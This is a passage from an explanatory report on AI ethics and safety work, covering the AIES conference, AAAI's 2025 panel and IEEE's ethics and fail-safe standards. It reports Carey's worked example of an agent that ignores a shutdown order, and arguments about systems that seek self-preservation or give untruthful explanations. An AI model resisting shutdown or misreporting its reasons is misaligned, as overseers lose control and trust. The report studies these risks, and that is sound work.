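The first meeting sold out, with more than 300 people registered, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). Each of four main areas had its own programme chair. Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired AI and jobs, and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University chaired AI and law. The programme guide, AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists an invited talk by Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT and another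 by the labour economist Richard Freeman. The sponsors included IBM, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers and DeepMind's ethics group. Much of the programme concerned jobs, law and fairness, but two groups worried about catastrophe also helped to pay for it. They were the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to human survival.

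### Papers on advanced AI

One paper at the first meeting, Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), took up corrigibility, the problem that IEEE's AGI committee had described in 2016. It examined the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot is uncertain about what people want. Such a robot has a reason to obey an order to stop, because the order is evidence that it is doing something harmful. Carey showed that a programming mistake can remove this reason.

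Suppose the online shop's complaints agent is considering whether to block repeat messages. It thinks there is a 40% chance that blocking would harm the shop, which it values at −20, and a 60% chance that blocking would help, which it values at +10. The manager then orders it to stop. If she would give that order 95% of the time when blocking is harmful and 5% of the time when it is helpful, the agent should now put the probability of harm at

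(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93.

The expected value of carrying on is about −18, so the agent stops. But if a programmer has forgotten to include the possibility that blocking is harmful, the agent gives it a starting probability of zero. The order can't raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The expected value of carrying on is then +10, so the agent ignores the manager.

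This weakness is serious because operators most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey argued for systems that would obey a shutdown order under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. He also described difficulties in building such a system.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 AIES paper, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen connected present harms with catastrophic risk. They argued that AI could make a catastrophe more likely without being generally intelligent. If recommendation software left people unable to agree on basic facts, for example, a government might respond much worse to a pandemic. The argument gives researchers who study misinformation and those who study human survival a reason to read each other's work. It doesn't address whether a very capable system would resist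 shutdown.

It is harder to establish how much of AIES concerned advanced AI. In 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published an analysis of papers from AIES and from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They examined whether papers dealt with concrete uses of AI and with the groups it harms, and found that the treatment of marginalised people was often shallow. Their categories don't show what share of papers concerned AGI, but their finding is a reason not to assume that any attention advanced AI lost went to careful work on present harms.

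AAAI's publications have continued to cover both AI ethics and AI risk. In October 2025 it published a study of activism among technology workers that catalogued actions they could take against their employers. It has also published a proposal for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. These two examples don't show how much AAAI has published on each subject.

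### A code adapted from ACM's

AAAI's Executive Council adopted a code of professional ethics on 28 January 2019, seven months after ACM adopted its own. AAAI adapted ACM's text, mostly by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". The rules on machine-learning systems with unpredictable risks and on systems that become part of society's infrastructure are essentially the same as ACM's and have the same weaknesses. AAAI did not add a rule about training dangerous systems or keeping them under human control, although its members knew more about these subjects than ACM's did.

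The code is intended to guide "anyone who uses AI technology in an impactful way", which would include a hospital manager who buys a diagnostic program. But AAAI can discipline only its members, for example by suspending or expelling them. If someone reports a violation, the Executive Council or a committee it appoints "may" review the report, so the code doesn't guarantee an investigation.

Under the code, AI professionals should explain the limitations and vulnerabilities of computer systems to the public as well as the opportunities. This fits awkwardly with the 2009 panel's advice to reassure people. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe is improbable can still say so, but would also have to be frank about what could go wrong.

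### The presidents' letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. AAAI's leaders published a much milder letter that year. It was signed by president Francesca Rossi, the president-elect and 17 former presidents, the earliest of whom had taken office in 1980. The signatories included Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Grosz, who had all served on the 2009 panel.

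In their letter, AAAI's presidents offered "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They listed errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They mentioned "longer-term effects" once, in a request for more research, but did not refer to AGI, loss of control or extinction.

They asked governments to fund university research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to give academics access to their models and to share safety information. The request for access was useful because outside researchers can hardly check a company's claims without it. Regulating applications would not cover an accident during training, before any application exists.

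Selman signed both letters. They are compatible, since a person can want both a pause and better-funded universities. But readers of the AAAI letter alone would not have known that one of the society's recent presidents thought the danger serious enough to justify pausing work on the largest models.

### How the 2025 panel worked

Rossi chaired the new panel, which began work in summer 2024. She chose 24 other researchers, who held monthly calls and met in person for one day in January 2025. Another 15 people contributed to particular chapters. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), appeared in March with 17 chapters on subjects including reasoning, hardware and geopolitics. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that Rossi announced it at AAAI's annual conference.

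Unlike Horvitz's panel, this one also surveyed the wider field. It received 475 responses, 67% from people mainly at universities and 19% from people in corporate research. Of all the responses, 53% came from North America and about a fifth came from students.

Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other physical systems. The report doesn't give a number for ethics and safety, but nearly all the percentages in that chapter are consistent with 160 respondents, about a third of the total. These people had chosen both to take the survey and to answer questions on ethics and safety, so they probably cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

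### Ethics and safety in one chapter

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They rejected the idea that ethics researchers study present harms while safety researchers study future ones. They pointed out that a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a safety problem today, and that building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong.

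They also offered an explanation for the field's reluctance to discuss the distant future. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when it lost support after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned not to speculate, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. This may help to explain why the 2009 panel was so comfortable. The winters gave researchers a reason to keep quiet about AGI, but they have no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous.

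Conitzer and Russell then set out the argument that people could lose control of AI, which the 2009 report had not done. It was largely the argument that IEEE's AGI committee had made in 2016, about badly specified objectives and systems that seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Conitzer and Russell called these two goals "logical necessities", which is too strong, because a system's goals depend on its design. IEEE's committee had called them only "likely by default".

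Much of the chapter concerns harms that had already occurred or become technically possible. Romance scammers used AI to change their faces during live video calls with victims, and autonomous weapons had "arrived in force". Researchers had also shown that a system designed to avoid toxic molecules could find them instead if someone reversed a sign. Suppose a program scores each drug by its usefulness minus its toxicity. If two molecules both have a usefulness of 6, but one has a toxicity of 2 and the other 9, they score 4 and −3. If someone changes the minus to a plus, they score 8 and 15, and the program ranks the more toxic molecule higher. Anyone who can edit the formula can therefore disable its safeguard, though a person would still have to make the substance.

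IEEE's committee on embedding values had admitted that it didn't know how a computer would represent a value. By 2025, developers could influence a language model's behaviour with instructions in plain English, such as asking it to prefer the answer that a wise and peaceful person would give. Conitzer and Russell wrote in the chapter that most researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier, but they also warned that such methods tend to be extremely brittle.

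Most of the chapter's recommendations were questions. One was whether ethics boards should review AI research, which they seldom did. IEEE's AGI committee had proposed review boards nine years earlier. Others were whether training a model on the whole web should need approval, and how anyone would recognise the early signs that a system was escaping human control. These are good questions, but the chapter gave laboratories little guidance they could act on immediately.

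In the survey, 75% of those who answered chose misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The published summary doesn't give a figure for loss of control. About 56% thought researchers on short-term ethics and long-term risk should coordinate more effectively. With 160 answers, the 95% interval is about 48% to 63%, so this majority is uncertain. One respondent complained that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

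Respondents considered joint conferences the most effective way to bring the two communities together, with 76% choosing them. AAAI and ACM had been running one, AIES, for seven years. Conitzer and Russell associated AIES mainly with the community concerned about immediate harms, even though value alignment was the first topic listed in its original call for papers. They had more hope for a new body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose first conference drew 700 people in February 2025.

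### The survey on AGI

The AGI chapter received most of the press attention. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The researchers pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and understanding of cause and effect. They also noted that AGI had no formal definition or agreed test.

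Most respondents (70%) disagreed that research on AGI should halt until there was a way to control it fully. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* adds that this majority included people who thought a halt would be unenforceable, but not necessarily undesirable. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, and that 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it.

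The press simplified these findings, as it had in 2009. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* described "a panel of hundreds", although the panel had 25 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* attributed the 76% to all 475 respondents, but fewer people probably answered that question because respondents chose which themes to address. Brookings also used the figure in a discussion of existential risk, where it needs careful interpretation because people who doubt one route to AGI may still expect it by another, and because the chapter on ethics and safety described dangers that don't require AGI.

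### 2009 and 2025 compared

Horvitz, Selman and Tambe served on both panels. Some of the 2025 panel's members and contributors had publicly called for a pause, including Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the AGI chapter.

| Subject | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of opinion | 25 panellists | 25 panellists, 15 other contributors and a survey |
| Publication | Interim report only | Full report of 17 chapters |
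| Loss of control | Members sceptical overall, with no reasons published | Chapter chairs set out the argument for taking it seriously |
| Route to general AI | Members sceptical of an intelligence explosion | 76% doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough |
| Verification | Recommended more research | Asked whether it was "hopeless in the age of neural networks" |
| Criminal use | Expected it but knew of no case of the attack it described | Described scams already in progress |
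| Machines and emotions | Wanted research on machines that seem to care | Asked whether systems aimed at children need review, citing a lawsuit over a boy's suicide |
| Restrictions on research | Proposed none | 70% of respondents opposed a halt |

The largest change is on loss of control, partly because different people were writing. Horvitz and Selman reported what most panellists thought, whereas the 2025 report doesn't record how many others on the panel accepted Conitzer and Russell's argument. Russell had argued for years that advanced AI was dangerous, and different chairs might have been more sceptical.

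The change on verification is more discouraging. Selman had once hoped to use provable limits as a safeguard, but by 2025 the most capable systems were neural networks that nobody knew how to verify as a whole. The chapter on reasoning gave more reason for hope, since researchers had proved narrower properties, for example that small changes to an input would not alter a network's answer. Such proofs are useful for a program that reads road signs, but they are far from showing that an agent will never deceive its operators.

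AI progress since March 2025 has weakened the case for the survey's scepticism about AGI. Agents have become much better at long programming and research tasks, which require the planning that respondents thought current systems lacked. Whether this counts against the 76% depends on what they meant by "scaling up current AI approaches", because developers have used more computing power but have also trained models to reason at length and use tools. If this is still the same approach, the respondents underestimated it. Otherwise, their answer may have been right, but it was a poor guide to how soon more capable systems would arrive.

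Members of the panel's report team discussed AGI again at the end of the year, in the first of a series of videos introduced in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

Progress has, by contrast, made the chapter by Conitzer and Russell more relevant. They wrote that the technical and regulatory means of dealing with AI's risks did not yet exist, and the panel's chapter on evaluation called for ways to test the safety of agents that act in the world. The need for such tests grows as agents become more capable, whether or not anyone would call them AGI.

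## IEEE 7000 and the standards that followed

The Global Initiative's proposals for standards became a numbered series of projects, beginning with P7000. The table lists the first fifteen, using IEEE's January 2026 portfolio of AI standards and *PARs Under Development*, a list from one IEEE standards committee, updated to July. Publication years come from the standards' official numbers, and a dash under "Start" means the date is unknown.

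| Number | Subject | Start | Published | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | June 2016 | 2021 | Active |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | By May 2018 | 2021 | Published |
| 7002 | Data privacy | By May 2018 | 2022 | Published |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | By May 2018 | 2024 | Published |
| P7004 | Data about children and students | By May 2018 | No | Unfinished |
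| 7005 | Employers' handling of employee data | By May 2018 | 2021 | Published |
| P7006 | AI agents for personal data | By May 2018 | No | Missing from the portfolio |
| 7007 | Shared concepts for ethical robotics | By May 2018 | 2021 | Published |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | – | No | Unfinished |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | – | 2024 | Published |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | – | 2020 | Published |
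| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | – | No | Unfinished |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | – | 2025 | Published |
| P7013 | Facial analysis | – | No | Missing from the portfolio |
| 7014 | Machines that imitate empathy | – | 2024 | Published |

IEEE has published ten of the fifteen standards. It probably withdrew P7006 and P7013 or let them expire. The portfolio lists P7004 as still active, which would mean it has already taken more than twice the four years that IEEE normally allows. But the portfolio isn't fully reliable, since it still describes 7012 as a project.

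Later projects cover subjects that the initiative hardly addressed in 2016, such as the metaverse and AI agents in business software. One of them, P7999, covers ethics oversight inside organisations that use AI, and companion projects cover the overseers' qualifications and the certification of the organisations. P7999 could supply some of the rules that the AGI committee's review boards lacked. No title in the series refers to AGI or superintelligence.

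### How IEEE 7000 works

The first standard in the series, IEEE 7000, describes a process for building ethical values into a product. IEEE approved the project on 30 June 2016, nearly six months before the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared, and published the standard on 15 September 2021 (IEEE, 2021). Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice-chair of the working group and had sketched the method in a 2016 book. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains it with several examples, including a fashion shop that wanted to track its older customers' location indoors.

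Before an organisation adopts the standard, its leaders must agree to support the work, set aside enough time and money, and open the project to a wide group of stakeholders, meaning people who have an interest in the product or may be affected by it. A "Value Lead", who should know both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the team but is not in charge of ethics, because the managers and developers are supposed to share that responsibility.

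The team first explores where and how people will use the product. In the shop, this would mean watching customers look for clothes and asking the staff what goes wrong. One group of students in Vienna read a list of ethical principles before analysing the tracking system, and concluded that privacy was the main problem. A second group didn't see the list but visited the shop and talked to older customers. These customers wanted help above all, and cared less about privacy if they got help in return for sharing their location.

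Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning that lists of principles can bias a team. The comparison doesn't quite show that, and better supports visiting the shop, because the groups differed in two ways and the second might have discovered the wish for help even if it had read the list.

Next the team and the stakeholders look for values by asking three questions, each from a different moral theory.

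- From utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: what would the system do, for better or worse, if people used it on a large scale?
- From virtue ethics, which is concerned with character: how would it change the people it affects in the long run?
- From duty ethics, which is concerned with principles: which of the team's principles does it affect that are important enough to preserve in society?

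In the shop, someone answering the first question might mention shorter waits or fewer jobs for assistants. An answer to the second might be that customers get used to being watched, and an answer to the third might be a rule against following people without their knowledge. If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question drawn from it. This gives Ubuntu or Confucian ethics a definite place in the process, which the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* had not done.

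The questions are open because the important values vary so much between products. Spiekermann and Winkler compare two voice assistants' replies to a user who said she was sad. The American one said it wished it had arms to cuddle her, while the Russian one said that nobody had said life was fun. The first reply expresses compassion and the second toughness, and neither value appears on the usual lists of AI principles.

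The team then sorts the answers. A core value is something people want for its own sake, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each core value has several "value qualities", the particular ways it can appear in this product or be undermined by it. For helpfulness in the shop, these include quick access to staff and finding one's way around. The team also consults the law and the philosophical literature to add any qualities the stakeholders missed. A customer may object to the sale of her data, for example, without thinking to ask how long the shop will keep it.

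Executives and stakeholder representatives now rank the core values using seven criteria. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and the organisation must not use people merely as a means to an end. The other criteria concern the environment, existing ethical guidelines, the organisation's principles, its business mission and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. The customers in the shop would probably put helpfulness first, but data protection law counts as an external obligation, so privacy has to rank high enough for the system to comply.

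The team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", which can apply to the software or to the organisation. It then asks what could prevent the product from meeting the requirement. Each such threat needs a "control", a feature or measure that deals with it. The team records the chain from value quality to control in a Value Register, which might contain these entries for the shop.

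| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy | Helpfulness |
| Value quality | Informed consent | Quick access to staff |
| Requirement | Customers can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople understand | An assistant reaches the customer within two minutes of a call |
| Threat | A customer in a hurry taps "agree" without reading | Too few assistants are working on a busy day |
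| Control | Tracking stays off until the first call for help, when the app explains it in one sentence of large type | The manager schedules staff according to the number of calls |
| Test | At least 18 of 20 older customers can explain what the app records and how to stop it | Assistants meet the limit for 95% of calls on a Saturday |

The values, the qualities and the consent requirement come from Spiekermann and Winkler, who also suggest an app with a big green help button. The two-minute limit, the threats, the controls and the tests are illustrations. "Respect privacy" is too vague to test, but a team can count how many of 20 customers understand the app. If only 12 do, the team has to rewrite the sentence or find a better control.

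The second chain shows why some requirements are management's job. Suppose customers make 30 calls an hour and each takes an assistant six minutes. That is 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep three people busy. Two assistants would keep falling further behind, however good the app was.

Where something critical is at stake, such as health, the team goes into more detail. It estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, chooses controls to match, and records the remaining risk.

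The team must be transparent throughout the process. It has to tell selected stakeholders openly how it chose and ranked the values, and the numbered entries in the register let someone trace a feature back to the value behind it. After the launch, the team can record in it whether the value materialised. If older customers are embarrassed when an assistant hurries towards them, the team can repeat the analysis for this new problem.

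### What the case studies found

Most of the published evidence comes from case studies by Spiekermann, Winkler and their colleagues. In three of these studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine company in Vienna, innovation management students identified 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many possible harms as ordinary development and produces more product ideas.

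These results suggest that people notice more when somebody asks them three careful questions. They don't show how many of the 54 violations were serious, or whether the company prevented any of them. A count of possible harms can also rise because a team divides the same problem into smaller pieces.

The telemedicine company had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it in response to the ethical analysis. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend starting the process as early as possible. An established product can still go through it, but the owner must be prepared to invest heavily, perhaps in a new architecture.

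UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, provided another case, a platform called Yoma. Its chief technology officer told Spiekermann that the method meant an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. This is encouraging from someone who had to do the work, but Spiekermann had helped to write the standard, and he was giving his opinion of the method, not measuring its effect on Yoma's users. Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of products built with and without IEEE 7000.

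### Well-being and bias

IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for measuring how an AI system affects people's well-being, was the first of the fifteen to appear, in 2020. A commenter on the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* had asked what the baseline for such measures was. A hospital introducing software to plan nurses' shifts, for instance, could survey the nurses about their sleep and job satisfaction beforehand and again six months later. It would also need to survey a ward without the software, because a pay rise might improve the answers everywhere. An unfinished companion project, P7010.1, applies the practice to companies' social and environmental goals.

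IEEE 7003, from 2024, describes ways to deal with bias when creating algorithms. It covers the choice of test data and the limits within which developers have shown that a system works. A bank might test a lending program on applicants with regular salaries and find that it treats men and women alike. That result is little evidence of how the program treats self-employed applicants, so the bank should test it again before using it for them.

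### CertifAIEd

IEEE also runs a certification scheme, IEEE CertifAIEd. According to *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a report by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, it grew out of an earlier programme whose criteria for accountability, transparency and bias date from December 2019. The scheme now has IEEE criteria for those three areas and for privacy. Safety is not a separate area, although accountability includes human oversight.

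An applicant first agrees with the certifier on the scope of the assessment. They then draw up an ethics profile of the system, which determines how risky it is and which criteria apply. Assessors authorised by IEEE examine the evidence, and a successful system receives a certification mark. According to a November 2024 announcement on Business Wire, 167 people in 28 countries had become authorised assessors.

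The number of systems that have passed is harder to establish because IEEE's page on the scheme gives no total. A brief web search found two. IEEE (2021) announced in November that Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark. The certified system sorted incoming customer requests into categories. RAI Toolkit's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* describes the project as a proof of concept between the city and IEEE, so it was a trial of the scheme as much as of the system.

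The other certificate went to Digicust, an Austrian logistics start-up. The testing company TÜV SÜD said it was the first it had issued under the scheme. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* reports that the process finished in summer 2024 after about a year, which is a long time for a small company whose software changes every few weeks. The article also says the criteria were derived from IEEE 7000. That can't be literally true of the original criteria, which are older than the published standard, but the two efforts ran side by side and may well have shared ideas.

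IEEE now also offers a basic review, which is less demanding than full certification. After a trained assessor carries it out, the company can list its product in a registry as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The listing costs $499 a year, and an upgrade to full certification costs $2,999. IEEE states that basic reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. The cheaper review may attract companies that would never have sought the full one, but many customers will not notice the difference between a product "assessed with" the scheme and one certified under it.

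### Adoption and the EU AI Act

IEEE 7000 became an international standard in November 2022, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it through a fast-track procedure. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) reproduces the IEEE text under a new number, 24748-7000. Adoption widened the standard's reach but did not test whether the process works. The text still carries a notice that IEEE does not independently verify the soundness of any judgement in its standards.

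The ISO edition matters most in Europe. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight, but leaves the technical details to "harmonised" standards written by European standards bodies. Once the EU accepts such a standard and lists it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. That presumption is a far stronger incentive than IEEE could offer by itself. The Joint Research Centre noted in 2024 that the European bodies could draw on ISO and IEC work.

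Soler Garrido and colleagues had already examined eight IEEE documents, including 7000, 7010, drafts of 7001 and 7003, and the certification criteria, against the Commission's proposal for the Act. Two experts reviewed each document separately, then agreed on scores between 0 and 1 for how well it covered each requirement. The score roughly multiplied breadth by depth, so a document that covered half of a requirement in half the necessary detail would get about 0.25. Several of the documents were older than the proposal, so a low score did not imply poor work.

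Soler Garrido and colleagues' assessment was favourable on the whole. They recommended that European standards bodies find ways to use the draft on bias, which was well ahead of the equivalent ISO and IEC work. They valued IEEE 7000 because it was more prescriptive than other international standards on risk management and focused on the product. They also thought an assessor could check compliance fairly easily, because the standard specifies the evidence a company must keep.

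They found four gaps in IEEE 7000, including that it mainly covers the early stages of a product's life, whereas the Act requires companies to manage risks after release as well. The standard also does not discuss in detail the risks specific to AI, such as those from training data or from models that nobody can interpret. A company could also follow it fully and still choose values that don't match the risks in the Act.

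The last gap is the most important for advanced AI. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought the process worked best when the team knows how people will use a system, and less well for general-purpose AI. The makers of a general-purpose model can't visit every place where people will use it, as the students could with the fashion shop, or interview everyone it might affect. IEEE 7000 is least suitable for the systems that had most worried the AGI committee, those that act in more and more domains.

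The Joint Research Centre's later *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements and that the European committee planned its own standards for many of the gaps. By September 2026 that committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The IEEE standards may have influenced some of them, but there is no evidence that any P7000 standard has become a harmonised standard. Following IEEE 7000 may help a company prepare for the Act, but without that status it gives the company no legal presumption of compliance.

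### Criticisms and replies

One objection to IEEE 7000 is that a good process does not guarantee a good product. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) argues that the IEEE 7000 series, like the AI Act, often lacks enforceable controls over a system's whole life. It proposes "gates" that would stop a system from moving to the next stage if it missed a numerical threshold.

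IEEE 7000 also encourages thresholds, and CertifAIEd assesses a finished system, which partly answers the criticism. If only 12 of 20 customers understood the shop's app, anyone who read the register would see the failure, while a gate would block the release. But somebody in the company would still have to set the threshold and resist lowering it. Catapang doesn't claim that his gates work better in practice and has left testing them for later.

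Another objection is that the company chooses the values. A gambling firm could rank excitement first, comply with the law on age checks and keep its register in perfect order. The standard does constrain a company that takes it seriously, because stakeholders take part in the ranking, legal obligations take priority and the criteria forbid using people merely as a means. But the company also selects the stakeholders, and its leaders decide whether they can accept the result. The gambling firm might consult satisfied customers and leave out people who had lost their homes through gambling. Outsiders may never find out, because the standard calls for open communication with selected stakeholders, not with the public.

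Cost is a more practical complaint, and IEEE has partly addressed it. Standards bodies often charge for their documents, which is awkward for standards meant to serve the public. In January 2023, IEEE made its standards on AI ethics and governance free (IEEE, 2023). Hong counted seven at the start, including IEEE 7000, in *Engineers Launch Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance Standards*.

Applying the standard has always cost more than buying the document, however. A company has to pay for interviews, a Value Lead and months of developers' time, and may have to give up suppliers that won't open their systems to inspection. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that the method leads to more sustained investments and better ideas, but they admit that not every investor will want to pay for it. A large company can absorb these costs more easily than a start-up, although the start-up is more likely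 to be at the early stage when the method can still change the product.

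## Standards on transparency, fail-safe design and safeguards

The IEEE work closest to the safety agenda consists of two finished standards and one unfinished project. IEEE 7001 grades systems by their transparency, and IEEE 7009 covers machines that need to fail safely. Both grew out of the Global Initiative. The unfinished project, P3395, is about safeguards for AI models. It dates from 2023, after the success of ChatGPT had changed how the IEEE Standards Association wrote about AI.

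### Five audiences and five levels

The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* called for standards with measurable levels of transparency, and IEEE 7001 is the result. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard in the year that IEEE approved it. It defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with an interest in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form that the person can understand. The draft standard covered chatbots and loan software as well as robots.

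It distinguished five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. These groups need different information, as the first draft had recognised.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level is a requirement that a system either demonstrably meets or doesn't. Level 1 requires what a well-designed product of the time would normally have, and some of the higher levels require techniques that researchers were still developing. For robots, two of the scales look roughly like this.

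| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visualisation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
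| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can offer the simulation instead of the manual.

### Scoring a teddy bear

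Winfield and colleagues scored RoboTED, a fictional toy teddy bear that connects to the family's Wi-Fi, talks through a chatbot on remote servers, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes and can shuffle about. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that its batteries might overheat, someone might hack into it and a child might come to believe the bear cared about them.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
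|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | A manual that explains the risks to parents, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Certifiers | 2 | A safety certificate for electric toys, with a description of the system and how its makers validated it |
| Investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, available on request |

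The bear scores level 2 for transparency to investigators. Level 1 requires it to record its surroundings, and level 2 requires it to keep a time-stamped log of its inputs, commands and movements. It could not reach level 3 in 2021 because no standard log format existed for robots in general. The bear's original design had no log and would have scored 0. Winfield and colleagues assumed that the makers had added one after the risk assessment recommended it.

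A system receives five separate scores and no total. It complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a dangerous machine could comply because it has a good manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore thought it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving all five scores. The standard doesn't set the scores that a particular product needs. Winfield and colleagues recommended using an ethical risk assessment, such as the one in BS 8611, to decide them.

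A company can also use the scales before it builds anything. In a second example, the fictional maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner aims for level 3 on the scale for investigators. It explains that it won't go further because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, an AI agent should reach at least level 4, since it has far more behaviours and learned nearly all of them.

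### What a good score means

A high score shows that people can get information about a system, not that the system is safe. RoboTED's manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the bear, and the warning counts towards the score even if the child does become addicted.

Language models make some of the levels look easier to meet than they are. A chatbot will answer "why did you just do that?", so an assessor who only checks that the function exists would award level 3. But the definition of transparency requires honest information about causes, and a plausible answer may not give the real cause. To apply that definition, an assessor would have to find out how the model works, which is still a research problem. The working group also debated whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what the whole will do. Winfield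 and colleagues cited research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

The AGI committee had wanted developers to know before release how a system would behave. The "what would you do if…?" function comes closest to this, but it depends on the system predicting its own behaviour correctly and reporting it truthfully. The working group deliberately did not consider AGI and expected IEEE to update the standard if necessary. This is reasonable for a standard that also has to cover simple products such as vacuum cleaners, though any update has to go through the whole balloting process again.

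*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that applied IEEE 7001. The robot gave people more information about its actions, with the help of gestures and signs in the room. The experiment suggests that designers can turn the standard into concrete features, but it does not show that manufacturers have changed their products.

### Failing safely

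IEEE authorised work on IEEE 7009, a standard for fail-safe design, on 15 June 2017. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form that set up the project, gave October 2019 as the expected date for submitting a finished draft. The ballot did not begin until November 2023, and IEEE published the standard on 5 July 2024.

The 2017 form describes the problem as systems that "remain operational after an intended or unintended malfunction", where "intended" presumably refers to sabotage. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) lists three causes of failure: environmental stress, worn components, and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. The last matters most for AI. A delivery robot with perfect motors and brakes can still drive into a new canal if its map doesn't include it.

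In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition with acceptably low remaining risk that a system can enter after a failure. A lift can stop and apply its brakes, but a car on a motorway has to keep enough steering and braking to reach the roadside first. A fail-safe mechanism therefore has to detect the failure, select a safe state that suits the circumstances and still be able to bring the system into that state. The 2017 form asked for "clear technical criteria" for ending a failed or compromised operation, so that an engineer would not have to improvise them during an emergency.

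The form also set out plans for procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system fails, using a weak-to-strong scale that would have resembled the levels in IEEE 7001. The summary by IEEE (2024) mentions methodologies and tools but no scale. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, the working group's chair, calls the result a "requirement-based framework".

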